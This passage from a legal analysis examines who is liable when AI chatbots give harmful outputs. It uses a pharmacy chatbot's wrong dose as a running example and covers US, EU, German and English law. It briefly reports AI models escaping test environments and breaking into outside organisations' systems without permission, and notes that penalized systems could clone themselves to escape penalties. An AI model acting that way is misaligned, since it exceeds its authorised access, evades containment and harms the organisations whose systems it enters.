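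Leibo and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a penalized system could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another. They suggest requiring deposits that a system forfeits if it breaks the rules, and keeping permanent records of which system created which. They also want the few companies that supply large AI models to refuse service to any agent without valid credentials. That last measure would not stop an agent running on a freely downloadable model, because it doesn't depend on those companies.

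Legal personality would therefore help most when the system that did the harm is known and only its owner is missing. Even then, most of the benefit would come from the required deposit. Without it, the father would win his case against the newsletter but collect nothing if the newsletter had already moved its income to an untraceable copy.

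## Whether an AI output is a product or a statement

Before asking whether anyone was careless, a court may have to decide whether the chatbot's answer about the dose was a product or a statement. If the chatbot is a product and the wrong answer shows a defect in it, its maker may be strictly liable to the father. American courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to statements, such as those in a reference book. They have often rejected negligence claims over such statements too, because a publisher generally owes its readers no duty to check the facts.

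Judges can decide this question at the start of a case. An American defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to assume that everything in the complaint is true and to end the case anyway because the law offers no remedy. If the model company wins on classification at this stage, it never has to show anyone its test results. If it loses, it faces document requests and perhaps a jury, and many defendants in that position settle.

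### The mushroom book and the flight chart

The leading American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1991. Tone (2026) recounts it in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group. In 1988 two people went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book had led them to believe were safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and for negligently failing to check the book.

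The court rejected both claims. It said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. Strict liability suits cars because a buyer cannot inspect every component, while the manufacturer can find defects, prevent them and insure against them. Nobody can predict an idea's effects, and the judges feared that the threat of liability would deter people from writing about practical subjects such as beekeeping. On negligence, they found that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. Tone notes that other courts have rejected similar claims about a nursing textbook, a metalsmithing manual and the health advice of diet promoters.

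Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, so the negligence ruling protected a company that passed on other people's work. The foragers could in principle still have sued the authors. A chatbot's answer has no author, so if a court treats the model company as a publisher, the victim has nobody to sue for writing it.

Product liability claims over flight charts have fared better than claims by foragers. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit treated a printed landing chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas, because two views of the approach appeared to share a scale but did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld strict liability against the same chart-maker even though the mistake was in a landing procedure designed by the US government. A model company that blamed its training data for a wrong dose in an output would be making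 much the same defense.

*Winter* did not reject the chart cases. The court reasoned that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was like a book about how to use a compass. It added, without needing to decide the point, that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

The distinction between a chart and a book is weaker than it sounds, because a forager who compares a mushroom with a picture uses the book much as a pilot uses a chart. The important factor seems to be how much judgement the reader should add. A pilot descending through cloud reads an altitude and follows it, and a daughter who gets a dose in milligrams from a pharmacy does roughly the same. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the case for and against a medicine is reading something more like a book.

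### How courts have treated chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on the question. Character.AI is an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. It argued that its chatbot was a service and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that software is not a tangible good.

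On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She included among the app's alleged defects its lack of age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms the company gave its characters, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She drew on a Florida decision that treated the ride-hailing firm Lyft's app as a product. A person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court reasoned that this complaint concerned the app's design, not any idea in it.

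The law professor Eric Goldman calls this line illusory in his blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Nobody can discuss the defects in such an app without discussing what it tells people, and Goldman considers the design itself a form of expression. A ruling in favour of Netflix supports this view. A family blamed the series *13 Reasons Why* for a girl's suicide and based its complaint on the algorithm that had recommended the show to her, but the court said, as Tone quotes it, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

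Probably only some features can be judged separately from what a chatbot says. An age check keeps children out of every conversation in the app, whatever the words, so one can judge its absence without judging any particular sentence. But a missing accuracy check, such as the dosage check the father might complain that the pharmacy's chatbot lacked, is a fault only because it let a false sentence through.

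No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. She refused to let the company appeal immediately (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the parties later agreed to settle (*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*). *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts, although lawyers on both sides treat it as a landmark.

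Plaintiffs have kept filing, and Tone cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", the National Law Review reports. In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google made a similar argument on 15 May 2026 in a suit over a man's suicide, contending that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to a summary of the motion in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April a federal judge in California let another death case against OpenAI go ahead, but that dispute was about overlap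 with state proceedings, not about products or speech, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a pending case that closely resembles the pharmacy example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. They contend that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That theory avoids the choice between product and publication because it compares the output to a doctor's advice. Courts have long held doctors liable for their advice, even though it consists of words.

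Congress could also settle this by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

### Software and information in European law

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that lists software among products, and its preamble mentions AI systems by name. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, and it excludes the content of digital files such as e-books.

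A chatbot's answer is hard to classify as either a product or a statement because it is information that software composes. The nearest precedent is *Krone*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 under the old Product Liability Directive. An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service with no bearing on the newspaper's qualities as a physical object.

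A model company would cite *Krone* and compare its chatbot to the column. The father's lawyer could reasonably reply that the horseradish error did not make the newspaper worse as paper, because paper carries any words equally well. A chatbot is made to give answers, so a pharmacy chatbot that gives dangerous ones is bad software. On this reading, the father is suing over the program and using the sentence as evidence that it was unsafe. That seems the more natural reading of a law that expressly covers AI systems, since many of them produce only information. No court has yet had the chance to confirm it under the new Directive.

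### The free-speech defence

In the United States, a company that loses the argument about products can still invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The defence has four steps:

1. An award of damages is an act of the state, so the First Amendment applies when the award punishes speech.
2. A chatbot's output is speech.
3. Someone with First Amendment rights, either the company or its users, has a right in that speech.
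4. The First Amendment protects even false speech of this kind against this kind of claim.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded an official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that a state uses its power when its courts enforce such an award, even between private parties. The resulting protection covers only speech. Tone, who generally defends the companies, accepts that ordinary tort law can govern what an AI system does, and cites an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. A chatbot that ordered the wrong medicine would therefore get less protection than one that recommended it, even if both ran on the same model.

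Lawyers have disagreed since *Garcia* about whether AI output is speech at all. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage of the case to hold that it is. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why the comparison holds. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand its moderation to an AI tool. Garcia's lawyers and some scholars go further. Media Law Resource Center reports the scholar Mackenzie Austin's argument that AI output is not protected speech because the chatbot does not understand what it is expressing.

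Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech and the only real question is who is speaking. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticises the ruling. The critics have the better argument on this point. If chatbot output were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor without violating the First Amendment.

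The missing author matters most at the third step, where a company can claim the output as its own. Peter Henderson suggests in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that model creators may have a right to channel their speech through a model. Opponents quoted by Bloomberg Government reply that a developer sets rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". Both descriptions are partly right. A company that trains its model to be polite and to refuse certain requests is expressing something through those choices. But a wrong dose that nobody at the company chose or knew about is much harder to read as the company's message.

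Character Technologies avoided this difficulty by relying on its users' right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad. Justice William Brennan's separate opinion rested on the rights of the recipients rather than the foreign senders. If a reader's right does not depend on the sender's, an output without an author can qualify for protection. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from serving.

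Listeners' rights still fit these cases badly. Goldman, who is critical of the lawsuit, is nonetheless uncomfortable with celebrating a right to receive messages when they allegedly harmed the person who received them. The daughter wanted a correct dose, and paying her father afterwards takes nothing away from her. The best reply concerns other users. Tone argues that a developer cannot review each output as a newspaper editor reviews each article, so fear of liability would lead it to block whole subjects and leave harmless questions about medicines unanswered. That would be a serious loss, but it depends on how broad the liability is. A duty to check doses against a standard reference would not force anyone to stop discussing medicine.

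Even if the first three steps succeed, the last does not follow from them. Libel, fraud and bad legal advice all consist of words, and American courts award damages for all three. AEI claims that protection for chatbot speech would defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. That goes too far, because patients win negligence cases over bad medical advice without proving incitement. Tone is more careful and accepts that a professional with a special relationship to the listener, such as a psychiatrist, owes a duty of care. He compares a general chatbot to a stranger, whose advice an adult can accept or ignore. The comparison has some force for a chatbot that answers questions about everything, but it does not fit a pharmacy answering a customer's question about a dose.

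### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may also shield American companies from liability. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". Brown explains in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that if someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta.

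Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information provided by "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and a company whose model composes a new sentence seems to meet that definition. Brown reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during a 2023 case about YouTube. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*, which an expert told Fortune (2025) was a kind of recognition that the defence would probably fail.

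AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal answers that this argument should fail when the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it, and adds Eugene Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words they have seen before. The remix argument is stronger for a system that stitches together quotations from websites. The law could also treat the user as the other content provider, at least when the user has tricked a model into misbehaving. In a paper that Reason quotes, Goldman suggests that the law might come to see the user and the model as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

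The rulings so far depend on what the AI system contributed. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a website kept its immunity although it used generative AI to moderate posts, with *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). In *Bouck*, Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped write fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook, and the court rejected the Section 230 defence. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the victims still lost, because the court later held that federal securities law displaced their claims.

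Henderson points out that the more a company shapes its model's answers to match its own preferences, including preferences for safety, the less those answers look like someone else's content. The unwelcome result is that a company that cared only about Section 230 would skip this shaping and let the model reproduce its training text.

Deployers may have a better argument than developers, although it appears untested. The pharmacy could say that it runs an online service and that another company's model supplied the dose. The strength of this argument would depend on how much the pharmacy had contributed. If it wrote the chatbot's instructions and supplied a list of medicines, it probably helped to develop the answer. If it only embedded the model company's chat window in its website, its claim to immunity would be much stronger, though it would have done less to keep customers safe.

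### Defamation without a speaker

Defamation, the tort for false statements that damage someone's reputation, is a hard test for theories of AI liability because it requires two things that a chatbot lacks. Someone must have published the statement, meaning communicated it to a person other than its subject. In the United States, the publisher must usually also have been at fault, and if the victim is a public figure, the publisher must have known that the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot also falsely told the daughter that her father's doctor had lost her licence for overprescribing. The doctor would need to identify a publisher and, in an American court, usually show that the publisher was at fault.

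In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that this was false and never printed it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the other signs that something was wrong. It also held that Walters had suffered no harm and had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the accusation was false. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew could make such mistakes, but the judge replied that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault.

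*Walters* was an easy win for OpenAI because the only reader did not believe the story. The doctor's case would be harder to dismiss because the daughter had no reason to doubt her pharmacy's website, and she might tell her father and her friends.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further. His suit alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and of links to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss it, according to Claims Journal (2026). She left the novel questions for later and relied on ordinary defamation precedents. To show a guilty state of mind, Starbuck alleges, citing the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. Adams declined to rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot can understand its own programming. This will be hard to prove at trial, because a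 chatbot that makes up crimes can also make up details of its own design.

German courts have found liability on different grounds. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. According to the publishers, it had confused them with unrelated companies. On 28 May a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google cannot use the protection that EU law gives to hosts and search engines (LG München I, 2026).

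PPC Land (2026) finds three grounds in the written reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims of machine-made falsehoods with no remedy. The last ground bears directly on outputs without an author. German courts had spared search engines from broad monitoring duties because people could not use the internet without search engines. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court did not consider overviews necessary in this way, since ordinary links already serve the purpose. The court also refused to make users responsible for checking the overviews. It saw a self-contained answer with no visible warning, whereas the Georgia judge had counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour.

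The contrast between the two countries is smaller than it looks. The publishers wanted an injunction, which in German law requires no proof of fault, so the court did not have to decide what Google knew. A claim for damages would have raised that question. Google has said it will appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Vetrugno sees German courts converging, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different statutes. But the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and the Hamm case can still go to the Federal Court of Justice.

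Volokh, a law professor, has proposed a rule to address the missing state of mind. A company need not foresee every falsehood, but once someone notifies it of a particular one, the company knows about that falsehood and should be liable if it refuses to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* extends the idea to inaccurate medical information, such as an invented quotation from a respected medical source. The court in *Winter* left some room for this because it did not rule out liability for fraudulent, intentional or malicious misrepresentation.

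The Munich case gives some idea of how the rule might work. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so correction was evidently possible. A notice rule would have covered the February search but not the January ones. This gap is serious for physical injury, because the first person to take a wrong dose is often the one who discovers the mistake.

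English law starts from the publisher's conduct. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce first considered whether the creator of an AI system is a primary publisher, who creates a statement, or a secondary one, who spreads it. In its final Legal Statement, the Taskforce replaced that approach with a test of whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A person is more likely to meet this test if they review the output by hand before publication or deliberately deploy the AI system to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

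The first factor by itself would reward a company for not checking what its chatbot says. The second reduces this problem, because a business that sets up a chatbot to address the public cannot avoid liability merely by leaving it unsupervised. The pharmacy probably meets the second factor, and would count as a publisher of the false statement about the doctor. The model company's position is less clear, since it supplied the means of publication but did not decide to put a chatbot on the pharmacy's website.

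### Classifying the pharmacy's answer

The dose itself harms nobody's reputation, so the father has no defamation claim. The other approaches classify it as follows.

| Approach | What the wrong dose is | Effect on the father's claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Winter* | An idea, like a sentence in the mushroom book | No strict liability, and the model company may owe no duty as a publisher |
| Chart cases | A technical figure for immediate use | Strict liability is possible against the maker |
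| *Garcia* | An idea, though the missing dosage check may be a defect in the app | The result depends on which of the two the judge thinks he is suing over |
| EU Directive | Information from a program that is itself a product | Strict liability is likely if the court looks at the program |
| First Amendment | Speech, and in the pharmacy's case professional advice | A serious defence for the model company and a weak one for the pharmacy |
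| Section 230 | Content that the model company helped to create | Probably no shield for the model company, and an untested argument for the pharmacy |

Whether the output is classed as a product or a statement affects the model company's legal position far more than the pharmacy's. The pharmacy owes its customers care whatever form its answer takes, and none of the American publishing cases involved a defendant with that kind of duty. If the daughter had put the same question to a general-purpose chatbot at home, there would be no pharmacy to sue, and the father's claim would depend on whether a judge thought a dose in milligrams was more like an entry in a mushroom guide or an altitude on a chart.

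## Liability of the developer

If a judge decides that the pharmacy's chatbot is a product, the father still has to prove that it was defective. Courts developed the rules on defects for things like bottles and lawnmowers, which behave much the same way each time someone uses them. A language model can answer a dosage question correctly thousands of times and then get it wrong for one customer. If the father cannot show a defect, he can still sue the model company for negligence, but then he must prove that the company was careless.

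### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. Many courts follow the definitions in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. One bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hairline crack and explodes. The maker is liable however good its quality control was.
- A design defect affects every unit. A lawnmower with no guard over its blade is dangerous even if the factory builds it perfectly.
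- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk, such as a drain cleaner whose label does not mention that it reacts with bleach.

Courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. In many states the victim must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the risk without spoiling the product. California accepts either test, and under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

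The wrong dose did not depart from the chatbot's design, as a manufacturing defect would. Every customer's question goes to the same model, which picks its words partly by chance because its makers built it that way. The error does resemble a manufacturing defect in that nobody intended it, most customers get the right answer, and it is as unpredictable as the crack in the bottle. The father's lawyer could also argue that the company intended to build a chatbot that gives correct doses. Courts will probably resist that argument because companies rarely intend their products to hurt people, so almost every failure would count as a manufacturing defect.

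The plaintiff has a stronger case under the consumer expectations test, because someone who asks a pharmacy for a dose expects the right one. The developer would answer that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. This is a familiar weakness of the test, which protects people less as a danger becomes better known.

Some invented figures show how the risk-utility test would work. Suppose the chatbot answers a million dosage questions a year and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. If one in twenty of those 100 dangerous answers leads to an injury costing $100,000, the result is five injuries and $500,000 of harm a year. An automatic check against a standard reference would cost $200,000 a year and catch 90% of the dangerous answers, preventing $450,000 of harm. Because the check would prevent more harm than it costs, leaving it out makes the design defective, and the father wins if it would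 have caught the answer he received.

Suppose the company has installed the check. Ten dangerous answers a year still get through, causing $50,000 of harm on average. A pharmacist could read every answer before it goes out, but that would cost $3 million, more than the harm it could prevent. There is therefore no reasonable alternative design, and a father who receives one of those ten answers would lose his lawsuit. If a cracked bottle that slipped past a good inspection had injured him instead, he would recover in full.

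A failure-to-warn claim also has problems. The daughter cannot tell from a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" which answer is wrong, and her father never saw the notice. The company could hardly write a more precise warning, because it does not know in advance which doses the model will get wrong. It could tell users to check every dose with a pharmacist, which would be sensible advice but odd on a pharmacy's own website.

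One American rule avoids the choice between categories. A court may infer that a product was defective, without identifying the defect, if it failed in a way that ordinarily happens only because of a defect and nothing else explains the failure. A new car whose steering locks on a straight road is a typical case. The father could argue that a dosage chatbot that recommends an overdose has failed just as plainly. The outcome depends on whether the judge sees the overdose as a malfunction or as part of an accepted error rate.

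### Defects under the EU Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), uses a single definition of defect, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, and must take account of how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. The definition does not require a claimant to propose a better design.

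The Directive's preamble helps him further by stating that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. It also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This second statement comes close to directly answering Matthias's responsibility gap, since unpredictability does not excuse the manufacturer. But it does not specify how many wrong answers the public must accept. If the chatbot errs less often than human pharmacists, the model company will argue that the chatbot is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

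Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. The father's medical bills and lost wages qualify. Whether he can also recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. A person whose only loss is financial, or who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy, has to rely on other laws.

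### Whom the father can sue in the EU

The Directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. When another firm builds a dosage application on the developer's model, the model is a component, and the developer is liable if the model made the application defective. The firm that built the application is also liable, as is any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. This could include a pharmacy that puts its brand on the application.

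When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, he can sue the fulfilment service provider, a firm that stores, packs or dispatches the goods. These rules suit physical goods better than software, because a Californian company that sells access to its model over the internet may have no importer, and there is nothing to store or dispatch. As a last resort, the victim can sue a distributor that fails, within a month of his request, to identify either an EU-based company responsible for the product or its own supplier.

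### Evidence and presumptions

To get evidence from the model company, the father needs to present only enough to make his claim plausible, such as a copy of the conversation and his hospital records. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include test results and earlier complaints about wrong doses. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an easily understandable form. According to the preamble, the company may also have to create new documents by compiling what it has.

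The father must normally prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective, however, if any of the following is true:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it was obliged to disclose.
- The chatbot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.
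- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle.

A dose a hundred times too high might count as an obvious malfunction, but a dose that is right for most adults and too high for a man with weak kidneys probably would not.

Once the father has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such defects. In technically difficult cases, if he still faces excessive difficulty proving his claim after the company has disclosed its evidence, he has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show why proof is hard. This rule matters most in countries whose courts usually demand a high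 degree of probability. In England, where claimants generally have to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, it would have changed less.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. With good records, it might show that the daughter left out a decimal point or that the model's answer matched the standard reference.

### Updates, unknown risks and open source

Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new Directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can still update. A company that runs its model on its own servers therefore keeps control for as long as the service lasts. If an update in March makes the dosage answers worse, the company cannot avoid liability by showing that the January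 version was safe.

A company can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. However, the Directive does not create a general duty to issue updates, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The company can still use the development risk defence, under which it is not liable if the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, while the product was under its control, could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence will rarely work for wrong doses, because researchers have documented false answers from chatbots for years. It is more likely to work when a system does something new. The father's lawyer would then cite the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour, and the company would reply that a preamble guides the reading of a law but cannot override its articles. A court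 could avoid the conflict by holding that the defect was the system's unpredictability, which the company knew about all along.

Contract terms cannot limit what the company owes an injured person, and national laws cannot cap it. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product first reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

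The Directive exempts free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a small medical model online for anyone to use would not be liable. If a company builds the student's model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects. The exemption ends when the supplier asks for money, or for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability.

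The law is less clear about large companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, change and redistribute, but some companies publish weights under licences that restrict use. A company may also give a model away to attract customers to its paid services. The European Union left national courts to decide whether that counts as a commercial activity.

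### When the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old Directive continues to apply only to products from before that date, so neither covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

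Developers change AI systems constantly, so a chatbot's launch date may not determine which rules apply. Under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as a new one from the moment of the modification, including when the change comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after an upgrade that lets it prescribe medicines, but not after one that only corrects a few wrong answers.

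Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. A victim generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company, so if the father's country is late, he has to sue under its existing law. The judge must read that law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. If the wording does not allow it, the father may have a claim against the state for the delay. Countries generally may not offer more or less protection than the Directive. One exception is the development risk defence, which they may exclude for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

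In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters little to the father, who can use the product rules because his injury is physical. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects, or a company whose data it deletes, still depends on national law to overcome the same problems of proof.

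### Foreseeable misuse

The daughter used the chatbot as its makers intended. Developers have a better argument against liability when a user sets out to do harm. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and victims and relatives have since sued OpenAI. One survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a federal suit that also names more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

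The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI moved to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No judge had decided whether the claims could go ahead when she filed that argument.

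American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. It makes exceptions for special relationships, and in *Tarasoff* (1976) the California Supreme Court applied one to psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. OpenAI can argue that it is not the gunman's therapist, and that the processing of his messages by its computers does not mean any employee knew about his plans.

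The allegation that ChatGPT helped him is different, because it concerns what OpenAI's own product did. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that someone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" owes a duty to the people within it. Under that test, OpenAI would owe a duty if it could foresee that some users would seek help with violence, even if it could not foresee this gunman. Developers do foresee such requests, since they train their models to refuse them.

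But foreseeing a harm does not prove carelessness, and it would be perverse to treat a safeguard as an admission of fault. The plaintiffs also have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. That may be easy to show if ChatGPT gave detailed help to someone who had announced his intentions. If each message looked innocent by itself, they would have to argue that OpenAI should have spotted the pattern.

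Spotting patterns is difficult at this scale. If one in a million of a service's 500 million users is planning an attack, there are 500 planners. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent users. A court could still expect the company to have staff review the worst cases, but not to call the police about every flagged user.

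Causation is the remaining obstacle. A deliberate crime usually breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm, unless the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after a series of burglaries is still partly responsible for the next one. The plaintiffs must persuade the court that a chatbot without adequate safeguards against violent users resembles the broken lock, and that the attack would not have happened in the same way without such a chatbot.

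Florida's attorney general has brought a separate suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law. A federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling does not decide who is right. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks other plaintiffs will probably use the suit as a model even if Florida loses.

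English law would probably favour the developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers developers unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or they could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce adds that the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable. This is sensible when a request could as easily come from a novelist as from a killer, but less convincing when the developer could have detected an obvious threat and never looked.

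The EU Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by hacking a badly secured product. The product must still be defective. Courts consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether it is, but the preamble's examples are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, and it refers elsewhere to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A plaintiff would struggle to argue that mass murder is foreseeable misuse of this kind.

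### Systems that act without instructions

In 2026, AI models from more than one developer left their test environments and entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* observes that no human had told them to, and that no settled rule makes the developer liable.

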